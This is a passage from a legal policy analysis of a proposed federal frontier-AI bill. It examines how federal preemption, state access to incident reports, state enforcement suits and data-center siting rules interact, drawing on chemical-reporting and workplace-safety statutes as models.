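Congress could tie preemption to the start of each federal duty: "Section 9 applies to a State requirement only from the date on which the developer must first comply with the corresponding requirement of this Act." This would close the year-long gap between when H.R. 9925 bars state framework rules and when its framework duty begins. It would not address a federal duty that started on time and later ended.

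A broader version would tie preemption to each developer's federal duties: "Section 9 protects a developer from a State requirement only while this Act imposes a requirement on that developer concerning the same subject and the same model." The company at 3 × 10^26 would come under state law on the day it left federal coverage. So would a developer whose federal duties expired or never began. The fuel economy clause works roughly this way, although it depends on whether a standard exists for the car rather than on each manufacturer's duties.

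Neither version clearly covers a duty that remains law but is not enforced. To cover it, Congress could add: "Section 9 ceases to apply to State requirements on a subject 60 days after Congress repeals the corresponding federal requirement, a court suspends or invalidates it, or its violation ceases to carry a penalty." The reference to penalties would have settled Farber's question about fuel economy.

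The hardest case is an agency that can still impose penalties but never does. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce, so judges would be reluctant to rule that a federal duty was no longer being enforced. A better trigger for suspending preemption would be an event that anyone can check. H.R. 9925 requires the Under Secretary to report to Congress on safety incidents every year from January 1, 2028, and the statute could suspend preemption if the report were more than 90 days late. An agency could defeat this by filing an empty report on time, but it would still have to keep an office open and issue the report under its own name.

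The table shows whether a state could require a safety framework under each clause. It assumes that section 9 covers existing laws and that, before anything changes, the developer is large enough that federal law requires a framework from it.

| What happens | Section 9 as introduced | Starts with the federal duty | Applies only during a federal duty | Starts at once; ends on repeal, invalidity or loss of penalties |
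|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty has not started | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher compute threshold drops the developer | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
| Court strikes down the federal duty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Congress removes the penalty | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Agency ignores violations | No | No | No | No, unless the clause adds a test such as a late report |

Congress could combine the remedies in the last two columns, which would cover every row except deliberate neglect. The June draft's three-year sunset was cruder because it would have ended the bar on state laws on a fixed date, regardless of what had happened to the federal duties. The federal chemicals statute has another kind of temporary bar, which pauses new state restrictions while the EPA evaluates a substance.

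### The cost of a trigger

Developers would object that preemption that switches on and off is worse than a stable rule, even a strict one. A company could prepare for federal reporting, lose its federal duties and then face three state laws whose requirements it had stopped tracking. Under H.R. 9925, revenue and spending are recalculated on the first day of every month, so a developer near a threshold could move in and out of coverage often. Opponents of preemption would also have a reason to challenge the federal rules in court, because winning would revive the state laws.

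The fuel economy dispute supports this objection. California and the Justice Department disagree over the words "in effect," and carmakers have to plan new models years before a court is likely to settle the question. But the Clean Air Act's clause has no such trigger, and it has also led to a dispute over whether states may act after a federal repeal. Leaving out the trigger makes the states more likely to lose that dispute, but it doesn't prevent litigation.

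Congress can reduce the uncertainty with better drafting. The bill already gives a developer 90 days to comply after it first qualifies as large, and Congress could give the same 90 days when a developer falls back under state law. It could also require Commerce to publish a notice whenever a federal duty starts or stops, and forbid states to penalize anything a developer did before the notice. A state would need the right to sue if Commerce failed to publish, since a hostile department could otherwise keep state law blocked by withholding the notice.

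A more serious objection is that deregulation is sometimes justified. If better evidence showed that models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations pose little danger, Commerce would have good reason to stop collecting reports on them, but stopping would achieve little if three states immediately required the same reports. An automatic trigger would let the states back in whether Commerce had acted on such evidence or had neglected its duties. To distinguish the two cases, Congress could borrow from Dodd-Frank and let Commerce keep the states out after raising a threshold only if it showed, with substantial evidence that a court could review, that the models it was releasing from federal duties did not need state oversight either.

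## Chemical reporting and workplace safety: federal programs that states help run

Congress can also reduce the risk of a regulatory gap by giving states a part in the federal program from the start. This arrangement, called cooperative federalism, already covers hazardous chemicals and workplace safety. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, companies send reports directly to state and local bodies. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state run its own inspection program if the federal government approves it. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress rewrote in 2016, blocks many state restrictions on chemicals but protects most state reporting duties.

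### One chemical form for several governments

Congress passed the right-to-know law two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law directs each governor to appoint a state emergency response commission (U.S. Code, *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, 2017). The commission appoints local planning committees, whose members include firefighters, hospital staff, journalists and representatives of the companies that handle the chemicals.

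By March 1 each year, a company that keeps hazardous chemicals above a set quantity must send an inventory to the local committee, the state commission and the fire department, but not to the EPA. A separate form on toxic releases, due on July 1, goes to both the EPA and an official chosen by the governor, and the EPA puts the data in a national database. If a dangerous chemical escapes, the company must immediately alert state and local officials in any area the release is likely to affect. It can do this by telephone with only the information it has at the time, and then follows up in writing.

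The EPA designs the forms, but companies had to report even if the agency failed to act. If it didn't publish a form, companies had to send the same information by letter. If it didn't set a planning threshold for an extremely hazardous substance, the threshold became two pounds, which gave companies a reason to want the agency to set one.

The law preempts no state or local law, but it does limit one kind of state requirement. If a state passed a law after August 1, 1985 that makes companies submit chemical safety data sheets, the sheets must match the federal ones in content and format. The state can still ask for more information on "additional sheets attached to the data sheet." Governors can also petition the EPA to add a chemical to the federal release form. The agency then has 180 days to start a rulemaking or publish its reasons for refusing. If it does neither, it must add the chemical.

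Because the law displaces so little, a company may owe overlapping reports to several governments. EPA's *Can state and local laws supersede EPCRA?* says the agency cannot excuse a company from the federal duties on the grounds that a similar state law applies. It is unclear how often the overlap has caused real trouble. For toxic releases, the extra work should be small because the EPA's filing software can forward a single submission to participating states. Congress also told the EPA to consider, before letting companies file release forms less often, whether state programs already supply the information.

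An AI law could copy this statute and give states their own right to receive reports. States would then still get incident reports even if the Commerce Department stopped reading them. That would partly make up for deliberate federal neglect, which a trigger in a preemption clause does little to prevent.

An AI law should let states choose whether to take part, rather than copy the chemical reporting law's order to governors, which is constitutionally doubtful under *Murphy v. NCAA*.

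### How section 18 separates reporting from restriction

The Toxic Substances Control Act puts the EPA in charge of evaluating the risks of chemicals and restricting them. Section 18 of the act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, determines what states may still do.

A state may not restrict a chemical once the EPA has found that it poses no unreasonable risk or has issued a final rule on it. This bar begins when the federal action takes effect and covers only the hazards and uses that the EPA considered. If the agency evaluated a solvent's use in dry cleaning but not in paint stripper, a state could still ban it in paint stripper.

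States also may not adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it, if those restrictions cover the uses under review. This pause starts the day the agency defines the scope of its evaluation and ends when it publishes the result or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. Restrictions already in place stay in force.

A state can ask for an exemption from the pause. The EPA must grant it if the state's concern has a basis in peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither violate federal law nor unduly burden interstate commerce. If the agency does not decide within 110 days, the exemption takes effect automatically, so the EPA cannot block a state indefinitely by doing nothing. H.R. 9925, the original FRONTIER Act, has no such protection.

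Section 18 leaves states much more room to impose reporting duties. It exempts from preemption any "reporting, monitoring, or other information obligation" that federal law does not already impose. However, a state may not make a company *develop* information that is reasonably likely to duplicate what the EPA has required. The distinction is sensible because testing a chemical usually costs far more than reporting the results.

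If the EPA orders a manufacturer to test whether a solvent causes cancer, a state cannot order the same test. The state can still demand a list of the factories that use the solvent, unless a federal rule already requires one.

It is less clear whether a state could demand a copy of the cancer results. The bar should not apply, because sending a copy does not develop information. But the savings clause may not protect the demand, because federal law already requires the company to report the results. Section 18 separately saves state requirements that are "identical" to the EPA's and carry penalties no harsher than the federal ones, but a duty to report to the state is arguably not identical to a duty to report to the EPA. Congress could have avoided the question by giving states a right to copies.

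H.R. 9925 does nearly the opposite of section 18 of the chemicals law. It would displace state reporting duties but would not expressly stop states from banning a model's release. The chemicals law makes more sense on this point, because an extra report to one state does not change what a company sells in the others. Section 18 also expressly preserves lawsuits for negligence and failure to warn, while H.R. 9925 leaves them to a general exception.

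Congress could adapt the clause for AI: "A State may require information about a frontier model that federal law does not require, but may not require a new test that is reasonably likely to duplicate a federal one." New York could then ask how many operations a training run used, which H.R. 9925 would not require developers to report. Illinois would probably lose the part of its annual audit that checks compliance with the safety framework, since the federal audit would check that too. It could keep the part that checks transparency reports and summaries of internal use.

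The pause on state restrictions would need to be much shorter for AI. The EPA normally has three years to complete an evaluation, and a developer may have replaced a model by then. A 90-day pause would give federal testers time to examine a model without blocking state restrictions for most of the model's useful life.

### State inspectors under federal supervision

The federal workplace safety law lets a state regulate any hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. Once a federal standard exists, the state needs approval from the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate the same issue. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down Illinois's licensing rules for hazardous waste workers because the state had no approved plan. The Court did so even though companies could obey both the state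 and federal rules and the state also wanted to protect the public.

To win approval, a state must show that its standards and enforcement are or will be "at least as effective" as the federal ones. OSHA's *State Jurisdiction and State Plans*, which reproduces the statute, lists other conditions, including qualified staff, adequate funding and a right to inspect workplaces without warning. Employers in the state must keep reporting to the Labor Department as if the state had no plan. If a state standard applies to products in interstate commerce, "compelling local conditions" must justify it. A state could rarely meet that test with its own standard for training AI models, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous in every state.

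OSHA keeps its enforcement power for at least three years after it approves a state's plan. If the program works in practice, OSHA can then hand over enforcement of the issues the plan covers. It continues to monitor the state and can withdraw its approval, though the state can challenge a withdrawal in a federal appeals court. Approval lifts the preemption of state law, and state inspectors enforce that law throughout rather than acting as federal agents.

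Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run programs covering both private and public employers, according to OSHA's *State Plans*, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. Six more states and the US Virgin Islands cover only state and local government workers. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, California is in the first group and New York and Illinois are in the second, so only California has experience inspecting private employers under this system.

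States do a large share of the work. Mining Connection reports that OSHA had 736 inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024, and that it and its state partners expected to have about 1,720 combined in 2026. These figures suggest that states employ more than half of the inspectors. State inspectors also soften the effect of federal cuts, at least in states with their own programs.

### What the audits found

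The quality of state programs varies. OSHA's *Washington FY 2024 Follow up FAME Report* (2025) praises Washington State's program and gives the state's workplace death rate as 2.7 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 nationally. The state's inspections may have helped lower its rate, although its mix of industries also affects it.

California's record is more mixed. According to OSHA's *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* (2025) on the state, California carried out 6,436 inspections in fiscal 2024, 10 percent more than its goal, and its average penalty for a serious violation was more than twice the national average. But 23 percent of the program's jobs were vacant, and three sets of state standards were weaker than the federal ones, although state standards are supposed to be "at least as effective." For example, a federal standard on walking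 surfaces took effect in January 2017, and California does not expect to match it until April 2028, more than 11 years later.

California says that many of its other standards are stricter than OSHA's, but it has not sent the comparison documents OSHA needs to confirm this.

The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) reviewed 60 of the agency's case files. Thirty of the complaints it reviewed had not led to an on-site inspection, and the auditor questioned the agency's reasons in nine of them. In two other cases, inspectors took more than a month to begin inspections that state law required them to begin within three working days. Nearly all of the 24 managers the auditor interviewed said that with enough staff, their offices would have inspected more workplaces, and more thoroughly.

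Federal supervision of state programs has also had failures. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2011) found that OSHA had not determined whether state programs were as effective as its own. Nevada had received favorable reviews even as the press criticized its handling of 25 workplace deaths, and a special review then found serious problems. Part of the difficulty, according to Safety+Health's *OIG to OSHA*, was that OSHA had no way to measure the effectiveness of state programs and had never evaluated its own program to set a baseline.

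GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), a survey of the 22 full programs, found that staffing was their main problem. Inspectors often left for better-paid jobs once the state had trained them. In Alaska, staffing fell by 54 percent in two years as inspectors went to work for oil companies. Nevada met only 59 percent of its inspection goal in 2011. GAO also found that OSHA could not quickly resume enforcement in a state once it had given that state full responsibility, so problems could last for years.

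These audits are old, and OSHA now evaluates every program each year, but the staffing problem has persisted in California. AI companies pay far more than most employers, so a state office that trained its own model evaluators would probably lose them faster than Alaska lost its inspectors.

Two levels of government still provide a backup. When California's governor cut off funding for private-sector inspections in 1987, OSHA took over until the state resumed them in 1989.

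### A shared form for AI reports

Current AI proposals use only parts of this model. H.R. 9925 would let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal incident reports, and the June draft gave states some role in enforcement, but neither appears to let a state office qualify to run part of the federal program. CSIS sees states mainly as places to test ideas, the best of which Congress could adopt. New York's equivalence clause, which requires simultaneous copies, comes closest to a shared form.

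A federal statute could extend that idea to every state that wants the reports:

"A developer shall file each report on the form the Secretary prescribes and send it at the same time to the designated office of every State whose law requires such a report. If the Secretary has not published a form, the developer shall report the same information by letter."

States could not require a different form for information the federal form already collected. Congress would have to decide separately how states protect confidential reports and who may sue over a missing report.

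In the earlier example of a model that disrupts a hospital's network, the developer would send one report to all five state and federal offices at once. The 24-hour warning could be a telephone call, as it is for a chemical leak, and the developer would correct or complete its first account in writing.

States could add their own questions to the federal form, but only about information that the form doesn't already require and that the developer can provide without running a new test.

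Developers would reasonably worry about 50 states adding ten questions each. To address this, Congress could have Commerce keep a single list of state questions. A state could use a question from the list or add a new one, but it could not reword an existing question. Each developer would answer each question once, and every state that had asked it would receive the answer.

States could also use the list to improve the federal form. If three states asked the same question, Commerce would have 180 days to add it or publish its reasons for refusing. If Commerce did neither, the question would be added automatically, just as a governor's petition can add a chemical.

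### Which tasks a state office could take on

OSHA relies on state inspectors mainly because there are too many workers, spread across the whole country, for federal inspectors to cover alone. That reason does not apply to AI. OSHA and its state partners expect to have about one inspector for every 84,000 workers. CSIS names only five developers that have agreed to let the federal government test their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. One competent federal office could read every report these companies filed.

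States would still be useful to the program, both as a backup if the Commerce Department neglects it and because their officials know which hospitals, utilities and police departments to call in an emergency. But each state has little reason to build its own version of a federal testing laboratory.

| Task | Best suited to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receive urgent warnings and alert local services | States | They already coordinate emergency response |
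| Check whether reports are complete and on time | Either | The work needs little technical expertise |
| Check ownership filings and auditors' financial ties | States with financial regulators | The work resembles ordinary financial supervision |
| Investigate retaliation against whistleblowers | States, with a federal alternative | State labor agencies already handle such complaints |
| Judge whether a safety framework is adequate | Federal government | Specialists can compare all the developers |
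| Test for biological or cyber capabilities | Federal government | The work needs rare skills and may need classified information |
| Set compute thresholds or suspend a model | Federal government | The decision affects every state |

A state agency might not tell whistleblowers that they can also complain to a federal one. According to Oregon OSHA's *Response to Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation Report For Federal Fiscal Year 2024*, federal reviewers examined 76 retaliation cases in Oregon and found no evidence in any of them that the state had told employees they could also complain to federal OSHA. An AI law could require developers to give employees contact details for both agencies, so that employees would not have to rely on the state to learn about the federal option.

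Before taking on a task, a state office would have to show that it could do the work. The 2011 audit suggests that Commerce should first measure its own performance. For example, Commerce could publish how quickly it acknowledges incident reports and what share it checks for missing information within 30 days. A state would then handle sample reports in a trial and be approved if it matched the federal results. This test would be much easier to apply than the "at least as effective" standard, which OSHA has struggled to measure across entire programs.

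Approval should last three years, and Commerce should keep the power to do the work itself during that time. If a state fell behind, Commerce could step in within days, which GAO found OSHA often could not do. The state would lose the task but keep its copies of the reports. A state should also have the right to sue if Commerce refused or withdrew approval, because an administration opposed to state regulation might reject every applicant.

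### The problem of California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. If approved states could inspect developers on site, California would do most of the inspections, and its officials would gain influence over models that people use everywhere. Those officials might be stricter than other states would like, or too lenient because California collects taxes from these companies and their employees. This is a good reason to limit state offices to tasks that do not involve approving models or training methods.

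California's workplace safety program also shows that money alone may not produce a capable office. The state spent about $105.5 million on the program in fiscal 2024, about 28 percent of it from the federal government, and still had too few staff to cover hundreds of thousands of workplaces. An AI office would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would need scarcer skills. More than a decade ago, California officials told GAO they had trouble recruiting inspectors with expertise in fast-growing industries such as biotechnology.

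Few other states are likely to employ anyone who can evaluate a frontier model. Most would not need to, because an emergency office can receive a form and call the right hospital. States that wanted technical advice could share a small team. The right-to-know law already lets states create joint emergency planning districts by agreement, and GAO found that state workplace programs had lent each other trainers. Congress could approve a similar agreement for AI in advance, so that California, New York and Illinois could jointly pay for specialists to read the reports that all three receive.

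## State access to federal reports and state enforcement of federal duties

Under H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, state specialists could read a federal incident report only if their attorney general had signed up to receive it. An attorney general who signed up could also sue developers for violating the federal duties. Both powers would matter more if section 9 displaced the states' own laws, because states could then no longer require developers to give them the same information directly.

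The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives contains two opt-ins. The one in section 4 covers incident reports and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The one in section 5 covers reports by the IVOs that the largest developers must hire to judge their safeguards.

Both opt-ins depend on regulations that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may" write, with no deadline. By contrast, the Under Secretary must issue rules on safety frameworks and IVO licenses within 180 days. If the Under Secretary never issued the opt-in rules, a state could argue that the statute itself gives it the right to opt in. The department could reply that no procedure exists, and the state might end up with neither the reports nor the power to sue. Congress could remove this risk by letting attorneys general opt in by letter until the rules exist. Trahan's November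 revision may change these terms.

### Which documents would reach the states

| Document | Commerce Department | States that opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from developers and the public | Full | Apparently full |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Full | Apparently full |
| Annual compliance audit | Full | Redacted |
| IVO's regular assessment | Full | Unclear |
| IVO's supplemental report | Full | Probably full |
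| Developer's response to an IVO's regular assessment | Full | None |
| Report on a model released confidentially for security reasons | Full | None until wider release |

Incident reports should reach the states in full, because the section 4 opt-in covers reports submitted to the Under Secretary, and the section allows redactions only in what developers publish. Commerce could try to send less, citing its duty to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know."

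The opt-in also covers reports from members of the public. An employee who reported an incident in confidence through the federal channel might not expect dozens of state offices to have a copy, especially since the bill would not protect her job.

Regardless of the opt-in, the bill requires a developer to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the hospital network example, the police or another such agency would therefore get a warning even if section 9 displaced the states' own 24-hour rules, but a state emergency agency would have no right to one.

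States see the annual audit report only after the developer has redacted it. Section 4 lets a developer black out text to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and does not limit the redactions to what is necessary. The developer must explain its redactions, keep the hidden text for five years and send Commerce a full copy. Even the Justice Department, which may request the report, is entitled only to the redacted version and would have to ask Commerce for the rest.

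### Full or redacted IVO assessments

An IVO must file an assessment with Commerce at least every six months. Section 5(j) requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the states that have opted in. But section 5(k) lets states opt in to receive "reports pursuant to subsections (f) and (i)," and IVOs' filings under those subsections are unredacted.

A developer would rely on section 5(n), which gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request. The provision doesn't mention state attorneys general, and a court could infer that Congress left them out deliberately. The developer could add that sending states a redacted copy would be pointless if they already had the full one. This second argument is weak, because the Under Secretary also receives a redacted copy under section 5(j) despite having the full one.

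The states' argument relies on the supplemental reports in subsection (i). An IVO must file one within seven days of concluding, for example, that its earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer holds. The bill does not provide for redacted versions of these reports, so a right to receive them presumably means the full text. Section 5(k) uses the same words for regular assessments. This gives the states a slightly better argument on the assessments, but not on the supporting materials, which section 5(k) does not mention.

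A state could still get those materials by suing. Courts can order a company to hand over documents during a lawsuit, usually with limits on who may read them. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the materials for at least five years. It is less certain that a state could subpoena them before suing. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court let New York's attorney general sue national banks under state law but not subpoena their records on his own authority. That decision rested on a banking statute, and H.R. 9925 preserves generally applicable state law, which should include ordinary investigative powers. But a developer would argue that a demand for its risk assessments is the kind of disclosure requirement that section 9 forbids.

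Section 5(k) also entitles states to "referrals." An IVO may refer any violation of section 5 to states, and it must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill calls both of these referrals, so a state could also claim a copy of the notice to the Secretary.

### Who settles a dispute over redactions

A state that thinks a developer has redacted too much of an IVO's assessment can ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction. The Under Secretary may read the full report in private and has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy.

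The bill does not require a developer that loses the dispute to restore the redacted text. But section 5(j) requires it to publish a properly redacted report, so leaving an improper redaction in place could cost it up to $1 million a day. The bill provides no appeal if the state loses, but the state could ask a federal court to review the decision under general administrative law, or sue the developer for violating section 5(j) and let a judge decide whether the redaction was necessary.

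Commerce has its own interest in these disputes, because a redacted passage might show that an IVO it licensed did poor work or that the department ignored an earlier warning. Congress could give states an expedited appeal to the federal district court in Washington, which would already hear challenges to emergency orders under the bill. Congress should also extend the review of redactions to compliance audits, where states currently have no procedure for challenging them.

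### How a state would sue

Suppose a developer reports a loss of control 40 days late, and Illinois has opted in. Each day counts as a separate violation when a court calculates the penalty, so the maximum is $40 million. Illinois can also ask for an injunction ordering the developer to comply.

Before suing, Illinois must send written notice and a copy of its complaint to the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary. If advance notice isn't feasible, it can send both when it files. The bill sets no waiting period, so Illinois could sue the same day it gives notice. For violations of section 5, it has to notify only the Attorney General.

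The Justice Department may then intervene, which lets it argue any issue and file an appeal, but not take over or end the case.

The department can stop Illinois only by filing its own suit. If the department sues first, no state may sue the same defendant over the same violations while the federal case is pending. If Illinois sues first, a later federal suit pauses the state's case on any violations alleged in both. The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft worked much the same way.

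Section 4's version of the first rule has a drafting mistake. The rule applies when the US Attorney General sues "under subparagraph (A)," but that subparagraph authorizes suits by *state* attorneys general. Read literally, the bar would never take effect. Section 5 has the correct cross-reference, so a court would probably correct the error in section 4, but Congress should fix it first.

The bill would not require Illinois to show that the incident harmed its residents. A federal court might still require some concrete injury, because the Constitution limits who can sue there. Illinois could more easily show one if the model had disrupted computers in the state or if the late report had delayed the state's own copy. The bill also does not specify whether the state keeps the money it wins.

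Even some opponents of preemption support state enforcement. In a letter published by Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, a coalition opposed the June draft's preemption clause but called enforcement by state attorneys general a legitimate proposal. Trahan's office had presented that role as part of the June bargain. In a document quoted by Roll Call (2026), the office said state attorneys general would "retain authorities to enforce these standards."

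### What a state can do about a cheap federal settlement

Suppose the Justice Department pursues the same late report and settles for $1 million. If it settles without suing, the bill does not block Illinois, because only a federal lawsuit bars or pauses a state one. If the department sues and then drops the case without a binding decision on the merits, Illinois can resume its own lawsuit. A developer would therefore want a judge to enter the settlement as a final judgment.

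The bill is unclear about what happens after such a judgment. It freezes the state's case "during the pendency" of the federal one, which suggests that Illinois could continue once the federal case ended. But a separate sentence lifts the freeze if the federal case ends without a binding decision, and that sentence would be unnecessary if the freeze always ended with the federal case. A court might well infer that a binding settlement ends the state's claim.

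Illinois could respond that it was not a party to the settlement. Courts have disagreed about similar claims under the federal hazardous waste law, which both states and the EPA enforce. In *Harmon Industries v. Browner* (1999), Missouri had settled with the company without a fine, and a federal appeals court refused to let the EPA impose one. In *United States v. Power Engineering* (2002), another appeals court let the EPA sue a company that Colorado had already penalized.

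Illinois might also try to sue over violations that the federal complaint left out, such as the other 30 days if the complaint covered only the first ten. The developer would answer that one late report is one violation, and that the bill counts days separately only to calculate the penalty. A claim under state consumer protection law would be safer, because the bar applies only to suits under the federal bill. But Illinois would need evidence of more than a late report, such as a false statement to customers.

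Illinois would find it difficult to object to the settlement itself. The bill gives the US Attorney General a right to intervene in a state's case but gives states no right to intervene in a federal one, so Illinois would need the judge's permission.

Developers have a fair reason to want some bar on state suits, because without one a company could pay a federal penalty for a late report and then have to defend itself in a dozen states. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed antitrust settlement, and a judge must find that the settlement serves the public interest. As a compromise, an AI law could make a federal settlement binding on the states only after a similar review, and give opted-in attorneys general a right to object. A shorter comment period would be enough, since few people would need to read the settlement.

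### Why federal secrecy rules may not protect a state's copy

H.R. 9925 exempts IVO assessments and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request. FOIA does not apply to states. If Commerce refused to release an assessment, a journalist could request it from the attorney general of a state that had a copy, and that state's public records law would determine whether the office had to release it.

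Incident reports have even less protection, because section 4 has no express FOIA exemption. Commerce would probably withhold most of them under FOIA's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, but it would have to justify withholding each one.

SB 53 does not clearly fill the gap, because its public records exemption covers incident reports that developers submit under SB 53, not a federal report that California's attorney general received through the opt-in. The state could try other exemptions, such as the one for investigative files, but the result would be less certain. If section 9 displaced California's reporting duty, the state could therefore receive the same facts in a document with weaker protection from disclosure than an SB 53 report has.

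The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 solves this problem. It encourages companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks voluntarily, and it exempts that information from FOIA and from state and local public records laws. It also generally bars states from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activity or bring enforcement actions over it. That restriction makes sense for voluntary sharing, since few companies would share information that states could use against them, but it would suit mandatory AI reports poorly because states could hardly enforce a reporting law without using the reports.

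An AI law should copy the exemption into its own text rather than rely on the 2015 act, which Congress originally set to expire in 2025. The June draft would have extended that act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but H.R. 9925 omits the extension.

The Toxic Substances Control Act allows broader use of the information but imposes stricter conditions on access. The EPA must give confidential business information to a state that requests it in writing and needs it to administer or enforce a law. The state must first have an agreement with the EPA, safeguards comparable to the agency's, and adequate legal authority to keep the information confidential. A state whose records law required disclosure could not qualify just by promising secrecy. In an emergency, doctors and first responders can get the information without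 an agreement between the state and the EPA.

Congress can probably override state records laws for these reports without violating *Murphy v. NCAA*. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that stops states from freely releasing drivers' personal information. The opt-in makes the override easier to defend, since a state that dislikes the condition can decline the reports. Congress could do this in one sentence: "A report that a State receives under this Act is exempt from disclosure under State and local law, but the State may use it to enforce this Act or any other law."

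### How much to share, and with whom

An emergency office needs to know within hours what has failed, where, and whom to call, so Commerce or the developer should automatically send every participating state a copy of the federal report. The federal form should have a technical annex, left out of these copies, for details that could help an attacker, such as how a thief got access to a model's weights.

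H.R. 9925 makes no such division and sends reports to attorneys general, whose offices are staffed mainly by lawyers. SB 53 handles this better by sending incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and letting that office or the attorney general pass them on to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

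Attorneys general need more detail for enforcement but can usually wait for it. JD Supra's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order Targeting State Regulation* describes a Pennsylvania settlement with a rental company whose AI platform had allegedly contributed to delayed repairs and the renting of unsafe housing. It also reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic" behavior by their products. Reports about catastrophic risk would seldom help with cases like these, but they would help if a developer advertised its models as secure while telling Commerce about repeated losses of control.

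Access on request suits this work. A state would name the law it was enforcing and receive the full assessment or technical annex under an agreement like the EPA's. This would keep most trade secrets out of most state offices. But Commerce could refuse or delay, so Congress should set a deadline of perhaps 15 days and let the state sue if the department missed it.

Legislators can do most of their work with summaries. To decide whether a 72-hour deadline is too long, they need to know how many incidents occurred, what kinds they were and how quickly developers reported them. The Under Secretary's annual report on incidents would give anonymous, aggregated information, but the bill sends it only to Congress and the President. Sending it to state legislatures as well would add little risk. But because there are so few frontier developers, readers may guess which company had an incident, and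 officials trying to prevent this may leave out so much that the summary is of little use. A summary written by Commerce also might not reveal that Commerce had handled an incident badly.

Classified findings need separate treatment because opting in to receive reports does not give state officials security clearances. A 2010 executive order created a program through which they can obtain clearances, normally at the Secret level. Each participating state could have two or three cleared officials, perhaps one in the attorney general's office and one in the emergency agency. They could warn the governor about a threat and help prepare for it. But they could not explain the classified findings to the legislature or use them in open court, so states would still need an unclassified version of the report.

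Some states will protect the documents badly. After a leak, Commerce should be able to suspend a state's access to the technical annexes and full assessments, but not to the short incident notices, because the state's residents would still need the warning. The state should also have a right to a quick court appeal. Otherwise, an administration that wanted to shut states out could use a minor leak as an excuse.

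## Data-center siting, energy and tax rules: how a preemption clause can leave them to states

A state without access to federal reports can still learn something about AI training from data centers, the buildings that house the computers. Data centers need land, electricity and water, and states and cities regulate all three. There is no obvious reason for a federal compute reporting law to override those rules, but a loosely worded preemption clause could.

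If Congress barred states from enforcing any law "relating to AI compute," developers could challenge state zoning limits, grid-connection terms, water limits and changes to tax exemptions for data centers. Most data-center rules don't mention AI and apply to any building full of servers, or to any customer that uses enough electricity. But a developer could borrow from the ERISA cases and argue that such rules have a "connection with" AI compute because they directly affect whether a company may build and power its computers. Requirements to report energy use would be especially vulnerable to such a challenge, because *Gobeille* also concerned a state reporting duty.

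### What states have done since 2025

Texas's SB 6, signed in June 2025, covers new electricity users on the state's main grid that draw at least 75 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 60,000 homes. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for a study of its connection, show that it controls the site, and disclose its backup generators and whether it is seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in Texas. In a power emergency, the grid operator can order sites to run those generators, and sites connected after 2025 must be able to cut their power use.

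New York went further on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), by May companies had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to the state's grid. The pause covers applications that were incomplete when the order was issued. It exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it does not affect local permits. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental study, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) put its length at up to one year.

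The New York legislature had passed a broader bill, A11560, in June. It would put a one-year pause on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Rockland County Business Journal, which expected Hochul to veto it. The bill would also make developers tell nearby residents how much energy and water a project is likely to use.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has since paused data-center permits across her state. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that Umatilla, which has about a fifth of Oregon's data-center industry, declared a state of emergency in October over the tax revenue it could lose because of the pause. The council authorized the city manager to pursue the matter in court.

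In 2025, Minnesota ended the sales-tax exemption for electricity that data centers buy but extended the exemption for their computer equipment to 35 years. It also imposed an annual fee of up to $5 million on the largest sites and required an early state review of projects that would use more than 100 million gallons of water a year.

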